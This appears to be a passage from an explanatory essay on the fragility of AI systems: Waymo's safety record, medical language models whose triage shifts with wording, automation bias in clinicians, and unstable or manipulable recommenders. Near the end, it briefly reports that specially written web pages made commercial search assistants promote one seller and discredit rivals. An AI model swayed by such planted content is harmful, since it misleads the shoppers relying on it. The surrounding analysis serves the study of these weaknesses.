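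But the fleet drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first incident and the last update. An update also helps only if the engineers have found the right cause, as the return of the closed-lane incidents shows. And every update can introduce a new fault. The bus problem began with a routine release that reached most of the fleet within a month, so distributing updates quickly can be dangerous even though it makes corrections more valuable. Companies can reduce this risk by sending each release to a few cars first, although a fault that appears once in ten million miles will probably not show up in a small group.

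### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo's injury record is much better than these incidents might suggest. In December 2025, the company reported 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to NPR. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. NPR also said that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers.

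The method is to divide the number of crashes by the number of miles driven, and then compare the result with an estimate for human drivers:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per mile / human drivers' crashes per mile)

Waymo's reduction in crashes depends on which crashes one counts. Figures from earlier in 2025 put it at 81 per cent for crashes that set off an airbag, 78 per cent for those with injuries and 62 per cent for those reported to the police, according to the Los Angeles Times. The last category is the broadest and includes many minor collisions. The newspaper also cited data from the insurer Swiss Re to support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

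Waymo supplies many of the figures and chooses where its cars drive. If people crash mostly on faster roads or in worse weather, the comparison makes Waymo's cars look safer relative to human drivers than they are. Waymo began regular freeway service only in 2025, so its earlier record comes mostly from other streets and is weak evidence of how its cars handle freeway construction zones. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars with poor brakes. Comparing Waymo's cars with sober drivers in new cars would be a stricter test, but the average is the right comparison if the question is what happens when robotaxis replace typical traffic.

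Reporting can bias the result in the other direction. People often settle minor collisions without telling anyone, while Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA. This makes human drivers look safer than they are and may partly explain why Waymo's advantage is smaller for minor crashes.

These objections could change the size of the advantage, but only a very large error would remove it. If there were really no reduction, the estimate for human drivers would have to be about 4.5 times too high to produce a figure of 78 per cent, and 11 times too high to produce one of 91 per cent. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is therefore strong on the kinds of road where most of the miles were driven.

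The estimated reduction is less precise for the worst crashes because they are rare. If human drivers would have caused 20 serious crashes over some distance and the cars caused two, the reduction is 90 per cent, but one more crash would lower it to 85 per cent. Deaths are even rarer. By the formula for tests without a failure, 100 million miles without a death would rule out only rates above about three deaths per 100 million miles. If human drivers cause roughly one death over that distance, we could not conclude from this record that the cars were less deadly.

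Raw crash counts can also mislead. The Los Angeles Times reported that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, even though the crash rate per mile was falling. If crashes triple while mileage quadruples, for example, crashes per mile fall by 25 per cent.

### Safer on average, with different failures

Driverless cars can avoid most of the crashes caused by drivers who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. They can still make mistakes that an ordinary driver would not, such as moving off beside a stopped school bus to get out of the bus's way. As with the aircraft collision avoidance system, an average doesn't distinguish the accidents a system prevents from the ones it causes.

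Crash rates also leave out dangerous actions that don't cause a crash. Waymo reported early passes of stopped school buses and drives through closed lanes, but none led to a collision, so they barely affect its injury statistics. In an average taken over 100 million miles, a fault only a few weeks old would make little difference even if it caused a few crashes. A company's past record is therefore weak evidence about the safety of its latest software release.

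Comparing human drivers with driverless cars in particular situations would be more informative. People also illegally pass stopped buses, as five drivers did in Austin on 12 January, and Waymo's safety board considered how often this happens before deciding on the recall. If human drivers do it more often than Waymo's cars, replacing them with Waymo's cars would make bus stops safer, even though the software fault still needed fixing.

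The average also shows little about who bears the remaining risk. Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers cause 100 injury crashes, one of which injures a road worker, and a driverless fleet causes 20, three of which injure road workers. The fleet has reduced injury crashes by 80 per cent but tripled the number that injure road workers. Waymo's cars did not injure any road workers in the incidents described here, but California's regulator cited the cars' presence in active construction zones as its reason for banning them from freeways. It still allowed Waymo to carry passengers on other streets.

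## Medical advice and the people who follow it

Most medical software recommends actions rather than taking them, so its errors reach a patient only if a clinician or the patient follows the advice. The harm depends on how easily irrelevant details change the advice and how often people notice that it is wrong.

### The same patient in different words

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared five language models with physicians on *triage*, deciding how much care a patient needs. Their 1,954 cases included posts from a medical forum on Reddit, invented messages from cancer patients, and exam questions. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to rewrite the cases in up to four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, and, for the forum posts and cancer messages only, making the language more colourful or more uncertain. With the originals,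 this gave 6,232 scenarios.

The models answered three yes-or-no questions about each scenario: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether the patient needed a test, referral or other medical resource. Ten physicians answered the same questions for 2,454 of the scenarios. Three physicians answered for each scenario, which produced 7,356 annotations. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The physicians' majority answer on the original version counted as correct for all versions.

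Even tiny rewrites could change the models' recommendations. In one case, a cancer patient asks whether a week of difficulty and pain swallowing is a side effect of treatment. The physicians wanted to see this patient and order a test or referral. The uncertain version added only two words, "some" before "difficulty" and "likely" before "a side effect", and four of the five models then recommended neither. In another case, a few hedges in a message about stomach pain made all five models recommend a test or referral that the physicians thought unnecessary.

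On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7 per cent of the time and the physicians 90.5 per cent. When the cases were rewritten to make the patient's tone colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.11 points. The physicians' accuracy fell by about 5 points on the same rewrites, judging by the paper's figures for forum posts and cancer messages. Part of the physicians' drop comes from the scoring, because each physician's own vote helped to decide the correct answer on an original case, which raised their scores there, while different physicians judged the rewrites.

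A rewrite can also change the medical meaning. A patient who sounds more distressed may be sicker, and some diseases are more common in one sex. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the rewrite.

| | Accuracy on all original cases | Average change after rewriting, where physicians' majority advice stayed the same |
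|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 points |

The physicians look stable in the table partly because the researchers excluded cases in which the physicians' majority answer changed after rewriting. These made up between 9 and 27 per cent of cases, depending on the question and the rewrite. The models' losses are more informative. GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B scored within 2 points of one another on the original cases, but Qwen2.5-32B lost more than three times as much as the other two after rewriting. MedGemma-27B was the most stable model, but it was less accurate than a program that always gives the most common answer, which would score about 84 or 85 per cent.

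Gourabathina and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of error. *Harm* is mainly a failure to recommend care the patient needs, and *overburden* is a recommendation of care the patient doesn't need. Most of the models produced more overburden than the physicians did, and rewriting often increased it. On the question about managing at home, Qwen2.5-32B produced less overburden than several other models but substantially more harm under some rewrites. The better balance depends on how serious each kind of error is, as it does when setting a gun detector's threshold.

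These results have important limits. GPT-4o wrote the altered versions, and real patients may vary in other ways. None of the five models is recent as of late 2026. The experiment also ends with the model's answer, so it can't show whether a clinician would have corrected that answer.

### Newer models and a consumer product

Tests of newer models give mixed results. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) added emotional language to medical cases. GPT-5's score on the paper's own index fell by 39 per cent, from 6.53 to 3.98, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 39.7 per cent to 6.14. GPT-5 scored well above Gemini 3 Pro with neutral wording but well below it with emotional wording, so a hospital that chose between them on neutral cases would have picked the worse model for its distressed patients. Gemini 3 Pro's rise is also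 a sign of fragility, since the model evidently had the ability to do better on the neutral versions.

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) found the same two models much steadier when they were given a chest X-ray together with up to five earlier reports about unrelated findings. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85, and fewer than 3 per cent of their correct answers became wrong. Open general-purpose models were the most sensitive. A model that ignores an irrelevant report may still react to an irrelevant tone of voice, so neither test can replace the other.

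Larger changes in wording caused more errors in smaller open models. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) took 1,000 questions from MedQA, a standard medical exam dataset, and had a language model retell each one in three voices: one clinical, one describing the patient's money and work troubles, and one drawing on family, tradition and bodily metaphors. All 12 models did best with the clinical voice, averaging 63.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 54.6 and 53.1 per cent for the other two. Those two voices led to 26 per cent more errors on average than the clinical one.

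One case describes a patient with frontotemporal dementia. The clinical version mentions "no hallucinations", while in the culturally framed version the patient denies seeing phantoms or spirits. Given the clinical wording, 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease, but given the cultural wording, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations, even though the patient had denied having any.

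The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and usually added some relevant detail, so voice may not be the only cause. But in 84 of the retellings about money and work, the language model had also copied in the whole original question, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical voice, a gap that missing facts cannot explain. When Singh and colleagues had each model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical summary and answer from that summary, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 9.8 to 4.7 points. The models could often extract the relevant facts from the patient's words but used them poorly when they answered directly.

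OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for consumers in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 60 cases, each under 16 conditions, according to the abstract in UNMC's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but it recommended too little urgency in 52 per cent of emergencies. For example, it advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to seek care within 24 to 48 hours. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health also recommended too much urgency in 65 per cent of non-urgent cases.

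The study's best evidence of fragility is that the advice in borderline cases shifted more often when family or friends played down the symptoms. Medical Brief reports that the odds of a shift were 11.7 times as high, with most shifts towards less urgent care. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. If the advice would otherwise shift in 5 per cent of cases, odds 11.7 times as high would mean that it shifts in about 38 per cent. The study found no significant effect of the patient's race or gender, but could not rule out effects large enough to matter.

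*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the test was set up like an exam. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions, whereas a real user would get a written answer and perhaps a follow-up question. In open models, the paper found that internal signals related to medicine were active while the model processed the case but inactive when it chose a letter. This is a good reason to doubt that real users receive dangerously weak advice at the same 52 per cent rate. It casts less doubt on the finding about relatives, because the chatbot faced the same exam format with and without their remarks.

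### Exam questions without the expected answer

A model's answer to a medical question can depend as much on the list of options as on the description of the patient. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct answer to MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this option was correct for 68 questions. A model that works out the diagnosis or treatment and then checks the list should choose the new option, because its answer is no longer listed.

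All six models did worse. The two models built to reason at length before answering were DeepSeek-R1, which fell from 92.65 to 83.82 per cent, and o3-mini, which fell from 95.59 to 79.41 per cent. Llama-3.3-70B fell furthest, from 80.88 to 42.65 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, though the article's text and table don't match on which model lost how much.

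Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the models match familiar patterns more than they reason. That is plausible, but the altered questions are also harder. Someone who has ruled out three options can normally pick the fourth without being sure of it, while choosing "None of the other answers" requires confidence that every named option is wrong. The study did not test physicians, who might lose points too. If they lost 5 points, most of the larger drops would be due to the models, but if they lost 25, the test would mainly show that the questions had become harder.

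### Accurate diagnoses and unstable answers

Medical AI has become very accurate on difficult cases. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* gave results for MAI-DxO, a system in which language models play a panel of doctors. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1 per cent for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3 and 46.8 per cent.

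These cases are closer to real practice than exam questions are, because the system has to find out the facts. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the system starts each hard case with a short description of the patient, then asks questions or orders tests, each at a price, until it commits to a diagnosis. A program called the Gatekeeper answers from the case record. If the record doesn't contain a test result, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, which may be tidier than a real patient's result.

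The emergency cases were not typical of all emergency patients either. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* notes that they came from admitted patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, so some of the unreviewed records may also contain errors. The test did not measure whether patients got better. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will use the system directly.

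A system can reach such scores and still be unstable, because accuracy does not measure how easily each answer would change. Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose a system is right about 83 of 100 patients. After rewording, it is wrong about 10 of those 83 but right about 10 of the other 17. It still scores 83 per cent, although the outcome has changed for 20 patients.

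High accuracy limits this kind of instability if it holds for both wordings. With 17 errors in each version, the outcome can change for at most 34 patients, which happens when the two sets of errors don't overlap. With one error in each version, it can change for at most two. But a high score on only one wording sets no limit, because the score on the other could be anything. MAI-DxO's published accuracy figures do not measure how it responds to a change in the patient's wording.

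For someone choosing between MAI-DxO and a general physician working alone, the gap in accuracy probably matters more than the system's fragility. The largest average loss from colourful language in the triage study was about 16 points. If MAI-DxO lost that much on the hard cases, it would still be right on 67 per cent of them, nearly twice the physicians' rate. This comparison is rough because the systems and tasks differ. MAI-DxO can also ask follow-up questions, which may reduce the effect of one odd phrase, or amplify it if the phrase leads the system to order the wrong tests.

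### When a hospital's patients change

Some hospital software predicts risk from measurements in a patient's record, so the patient's choice of words matters less, but it can still fail through distribution shift. A well-known example is a model from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems. It estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The original version was a weighted sum of measurements, not a neural network, but a change in patients can cause errors in both kinds of model.

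*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. According to Epic's documents, the model would give a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 76 to 83 per cent of the time. In the study, it did so 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18 per cent of stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. Of the alerts, 12 per cent were right, so staff would have to check about eight to find one case.

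Distribution shift explains only part of this gap, because Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) gives a clearer example from the same hospital, which switched the model off in April 2020 after the pandemic led to spurious alerts. The model's constants had not changed, but many patients now had a fever because of COVID-19, so a fever was no longer the same evidence of bacterial sepsis.

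Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it, as the news site STAT reported in 2022. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but a sepsis model can also rely on signs that doctors already suspect an infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the Epic model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time using predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 53 per cent of the time using only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill came from those signs. If doctors began to wait for the alert before ordering tests, the signs would disappear from the data and the alerts would become less accurate.

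### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

A clinician who reviews each recommendation could correct these errors, but *automation bias* makes this less likely. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice when their own evidence should make them doubt it. Researchers measure it by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and sorted them into the standard categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

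| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Each radiologist saw both right and wrong suggestions, so differences between people cannot explain the drop. In this artificial setting, however, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, which gave attentive radiologists many chances to become suspicious. A real product would probably make fewer errors, and people who rarely see errors may watch less closely, as the safety driver did in Tempe.

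A larger simulation with 223 health professionals found that wrong AI advice made their diagnoses significantly less accurate than when they had no advice. Correct advice raised their chance of a correct decision tenfold, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This figure must refer to odds, because a probability already above 10 per cent cannot grow tenfold. For a clinician who is right half the time, multiplying the odds by ten means being right about 91 per cent of the time.

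The evidence on experience is less consistent. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a randomised simulation in which 20 trainee radiologists judged written breast-imaging cases. More advanced training had a strong protective effect (odds ratio 0.09), but a result from 20 people is uncertain. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites research in which experts rated the quality of AI advice lower than non-experts did, yet made about as many errors when it was wrong. A low opinion of a system does not help a reader recognise which of its suggestions is wrong. In the mammogram results, experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists lost 37 points, which suggests how both findings can be true.

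Outside simulations, wrong advice has led to wrong treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of the cases, and in 10 per cent, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent blood clots. Drugs that prevent clots also make serious bleeding more likely, so a wrong label can harm a patient even though a doctor has to sign the prescription.

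In the simulations, researchers introduced the errors themselves, so the results show how clinicians respond to wrong answers, not how often a fragile network would produce them. But clinicians usually see only the answer, and nothing in a triage recommendation would show them that two hedging words had reversed it.

### Members of the public who use a chatbot

Patients who ask a chatbot for advice have less medical knowledge to check it with. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK in 2024. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten written scenarios, listed conditions that might explain them, and chose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a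 control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People who used the same models named one less than 34.5 per cent of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one compared with people who used the models. People who used the models chose the right course of action less than 44.2 per cent of the time, which was no better than the control group.

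A relevant condition came up in 65.7 to 73.2 per cent of the conversations, depending on the model. The models therefore lost some accuracy because they had to rely on what users told them. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important facts. Users also left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. Only 34 per cent of the conditions that the models suggested were correct, and people were not much better than chance at picking the right ones.

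Most of this loss comes from poor communication rather than fragility, but in one extreme case two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar messages and received inconsistent advice. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. The small difference in wording may have caused this, or the model may have varied at random, as chatbots do even with identical messages. Sending each message a hundred times would distinguish the two explanations. Either way, neither user could see the advice the other had received.

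Testing with simulated patients instead of people would have missed the problem. When Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients, the simulated patients found a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, and they did well on different scenarios than people did. Newer chatbots know more medicine and may ask better questions, so the 2024 figures probably understate what people can achieve with chatbots now. But the older models already did very well on their own, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement reaches users.

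### When a reviewer catches the error

Whether review helps depends on how often the reviewer corrects wrong advice and how often the reviewer overrules advice that was right. Let e be the share of cases in which the software is wrong. Let w be the chance that the final decision is wrong when the advice is wrong, and r the chance that it is wrong when the advice is right. Then

final error rate = e w + (1 − e) r

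For the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, w was 54.5 per cent and r was 17.7 per cent. If the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the formula gives a final error rate of about 19.5 per cent, nearly four times that of the software alone. Their review reduces the error rate only if the software is wrong in more than 28 per cent of cases. For the inexperienced radiologists, the threshold is about 51 per cent.

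This calculation probably makes review look worse than it is. It counts any difference from the reference category as an error, even if the patient would have received the same care, and w and r might change if the software were more reliable. But other studies that Bean and colleagues cite found results in the same direction. In one, radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both did worse than the AI alone. In another, physicians with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than those without one, and the model alone did best.

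Review is most useful when the reviewer has independent evidence and can check the advice easily. A physician who reads the model's recommendation first may never form a separate opinion, but one who has already read the message about painful swallowing and decided to see the patient has a reason to question advice to stay at home. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more when advice is harder to verify; showing them the reasons for it does not reliably help and can increase their trust in wrong answers.

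If a chatbot wrongly sends a healthy person to a clinic, a clinician examines that person and can correct the mistake after an unnecessary visit. If it wrongly tells a sick person to stay at home, no clinician sees the case until the patient gets worse or asks someone else. Human review therefore tends to catch unnecessary visits but miss the harmful errors, unless someone also checks on the people the chatbot told to stay home.

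## Ranking products and content

A recommender gives every candidate a score, such as the predicted chance that the customer will click on it, sorts the candidates by score and shows the top few. Shoppers rarely see the products left out, even those just below the cut-off, so they have little chance to correct a faulty ranking, whereas a doctor can overrule a recommendation.

### When two items are nearly tied

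Suppose product A deserves a score of 0.50 and product B 0.49, and that only one place is left on the page. Retraining, a few new clicks or rounding disturbs each score by independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The noise in the difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of √(0.02² + 0.02²), or about 0.028. B overtakes A with probability

Φ(−0.01 / 0.028) ≈ 0.36

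where Φ is the bell curve's cumulative distribution. B therefore takes the place 36 per cent of the time. If the gap were 0.1 instead of 0.01, B would take it about once in 5,000 times.

When noise in the scores swaps products A and B, the customer loses little, because the system rates them almost equally. The sellers have much more at stake, since only one of them gets the views. Some noise may even be fairer to them, because without it B would never appear, although it is nearly as good as A. If the noise varies from day to day, both products appear some of the time. But if the shop trains a network once and keeps it for months, the noise stays the same, and one seller gets all the views by luck.

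### One click and everyone's list

The noise in one user's recommendations can come from another user's behaviour. In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022) trained four recommenders that predict a user's next choice from earlier ones. The four datasets, which included music plays and visits to places, each held between about 134,000 and 1.3 million interactions. They trained each recommender twice from the same random starting point, the second time with a single interaction deleted, replaced or added. Without that change, the two networks would have been identical.

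The change altered every user's list but barely affected accuracy. In one comparison, the correct next item was in the top ten 89.76 per cent of the time before the change and 89.68 per cent after it. Oh and colleagues give two reasons why the lists changed. First, one altered interaction slightly changes an early update of the weights, and every later update builds on the result. Second, training rewards the network only for ranking the one correct item highly, so it does not constrain the order of the other items.

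It is harder to tell how much the lists changed. Oh and colleagues used rank-biased overlap, which takes the share of items that two lists have in common at each depth (top one, top two, top three and so on) and averages these shares, with most weight meant to go to the top of the list. Most scores were between 0.75 and 0.95, where 1 means identical lists and, according to the paper, about 0.5 means a random order. But with the paper's formula and recommended setting, two random orderings of the 5,597 places in one dataset would score about 0.002. They would score 0.5 only if all depths counted about equally. The published scores therefore probably describe whole lists, including thousands of places that nobody would scroll down to.

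The group's later work is clearer about the top of the list. In *FINEST*, Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2024) deleted a random 0.1 per cent of the interactions in the music dataset. They compared the top tens before and after using the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items in both lists by the number of items in at least one. Two lists of ten with five items in common score 0.33. The three recommenders scored between 0.27 and 0.32, so more than half of a typical user's top ten changed.

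The paper's remedy, also called FINEST, stores the lists that a trained network produces, then trains the network further on slightly altered data and penalises changes in the order of the top items. This raised the similarity to between 0.48 and 0.66, or roughly six to eight shared items out of ten, and accuracy rose slightly. However, a network trained to preserve its old lists may adapt more slowly when people's tastes really change. In preliminary tests, *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (2025) found that the most stable of three methods adapted less well to new data than the other two.

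Small changes other than a single click can probably also alter recommendations. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (2026), which studies networks that predict missing facts in databases, found that each source of randomness in training was enough to make the predictions unstable, and that changing the hardware had as large an effect as changing the random seed. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) points out that most recommender studies report only one training run, so published results seldom reveal such variation.

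### Fake users

Anyone who can open accounts in a shop can add to its training data. In a *data-poisoning attack*, someone creates fake users whose activity changes what the recommender learns. *Spattack* (2025) distinguishes attacks that promote a chosen item from attacks that make everyone's recommendations worse, and considers the first kind more harmful because it may go unnoticed. The paper also says earlier attacks generally had limited effect and often relied on the unrealistic assumption that the attacker could see every customer's history.

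Oh and colleagues compared random deletions with deleting the interaction that the most later interactions depended on. For the recommender that had been steadiest under random deletions of place visits, the overlap score fell from 0.93 with random deletions to 0.67 with the chosen one. For another recommender, it fell only from 0.78 to 0.77. As with image classifiers, stability under random changes was poor evidence of stability under chosen ones. An outsider can't delete other people's records, but the paper reports similar results for added interactions. The users who got the least accurate recommendations also saw the largest changes in their top tens.

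Shops can defend themselves by looking for fake accounts or by making training less sensitive to them. *IndirectAD* (2025), a paper on item promotion, cites work on programs that detect suspicious profiles. In the FINEST experiments, training designed to resist poisoning did little to keep the lists stable. With the deletions chosen for maximum effect, one recommender kept about 3.3 of its top ten items with ordinary training, 3.5 with anti-poisoning training and 6.8 with FINEST. The comparison is a little unfair to anti-poisoning methods, which aim to keep the correct item near the top rather than preserve the whole list.

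*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) lists lost trust and unfair competition as the harms of such attacks. Both are plausible, but a drop in an overlap score does not measure either of them.

### Assistants that choose the product

A language model that shops for someone also chooses what to buy, so the customer may never see a list of products. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop to test what influences that choice. Each page showed eight products, such as staplers or fitness watches, in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions, assigned labels at random, and varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They then asked three models to buy whatever would suit a typical person.

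The table shows how each change, on its own, affects a product that the model would otherwise buy 10 per cent of the time. The paper gives the figures for every row except the top one, which were calculated from its estimates in the same way.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
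| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Only the effect of position is a clear case of fragility. A rating is evidence about a product, and a shop's endorsement may be too, but the researchers chose each product's place on the page at random, so it is irrelevant. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving up a row helped a seller about as much as halving the price. GPT-4.1 favored the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two, so no single position is best for all three.

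Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The position bias also persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a picture of the page, so it does not come from how they process images. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. After such an update, a seller could suddenly lose customers even if the product, price and page stayed the same.

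The experiment also tested rewritten descriptions. Another language model was given data on how well each product sold and rewrote one product's description, with instructions not to invent features. In three-quarters of the combinations of product type and shopping model, sales did not change significantly. In the rest, sales sometimes changed a lot, and one phone cover gained 23.6 percentage points of market share.

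When one listing was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick it in 28.7 per cent of trials. Each such mistake harms the shopper only slightly, and the models made fewer of them when the differences between listings were larger.

### Tests in 2026

No 2026 study discussed here repeats this experiment exactly, but three test parts of it. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels and then swapped the order of the options. Five small models, each with at most about eight billion weights, picked the first option 88 to 100 per cent of the time. Kireyev found that more capable models generally chose more consistently.

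Kireyev counts the other 23 models as engaging with the task, but the test for this is lenient. One of them picked the first hotel 80.7 per cent of the time, the highest rate in the group. If a model has that rate over both orders of each pair, swapping the order must change its choice in at least 61 per cent of pairs. A model that chooses the same hotel in both orders picks the first option in one of them, which gives a rate of 50 per cent. Only pairs in which the model picks the first option both times can raise the rate above that.

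Models that read the options carefully can still make very different purchases. Given the same choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. This is a difference in preferences, not fragility, but it would noticeably change what a customer pays if their assistant switched models.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured wording's effect as a price difference. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it half the time. They balanced the order of the products so that position could not explain the result. For GPT-4o, "Recommended by audio experts" on a pair of headphones offset a 19.8 per cent price increase, while "Only a few left in stock" offset 1.6 per cent.

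An expert's recommendation could be useful information, so a stricter test described two products with the same fact in different words: "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". GPT-4o accepted a price 22.3 per cent higher for the first wording, or about $29 on a $130 product, while Llama-3.3-70B accepted no increase. Changing a percentage to a fraction had no effect on GPT-4o. The effect of rewording thus depends on the model and the wording. Most of the models in this test were already old by 2026.

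The wording of a customer's question also affects which brands a model recommends. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, asked GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recommend products and services using web search. When they repeated a question word for word, the Jaccard similarity of the recommended brands was 0.50 to 0.61. When they changed only the phrasing, for instance from "best CRM" to "top CRM" (software for managing customer relations), the similarity was 0.29. For lists of equal length, this means two answers share about 70 per cent of their brands after an exact repeat and about 45 per cent after a rewording. Letting the models reason for longer did not narrow the gap.

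Jack and colleagues measured repeats and rewordings on different sets of questions, so some of the gap may come from the questions. Still, the similarity for exact repeats was strikingly low. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* similarly reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI search each returned the same list of brands less than 1 per cent of the time. That figure makes the lists seem less consistent than they were, because two lists count as different if they differ by a single brand. How often a brand appeared over many answers varied less.

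Sellers can exploit this sensitivity to text. Buecheler and colleagues cite research in which specially written web pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competitors'. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended all the products less often. Each seller has a reason to join in, even though they would all do better if nobody did.

### What people see becomes training data

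People can click only on what a recommender shows them, and the shop trains the next version on those clicks. Suppose products A and B are equally good, but 30 per cent of visitors click on whichever is in first place and 10 per cent on whichever is in second. If noise puts A first, 1,000 visitors give A 300 clicks and B 100. A network that learns from the raw counts will score A at 0.30 and B at 0.10. With the noise from the earlier example, the chance that B overtakes A is then less than one in a trillion.

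One product's lucky start has given it a lasting lead, which the data seem to justify. As with a drifting car, the system's output has changed its next input, but over weeks instead of fractions of a second. Engineers can correct for this by comparing each item's clicks with the usual number for its position. In this example, the two products would then score equally.

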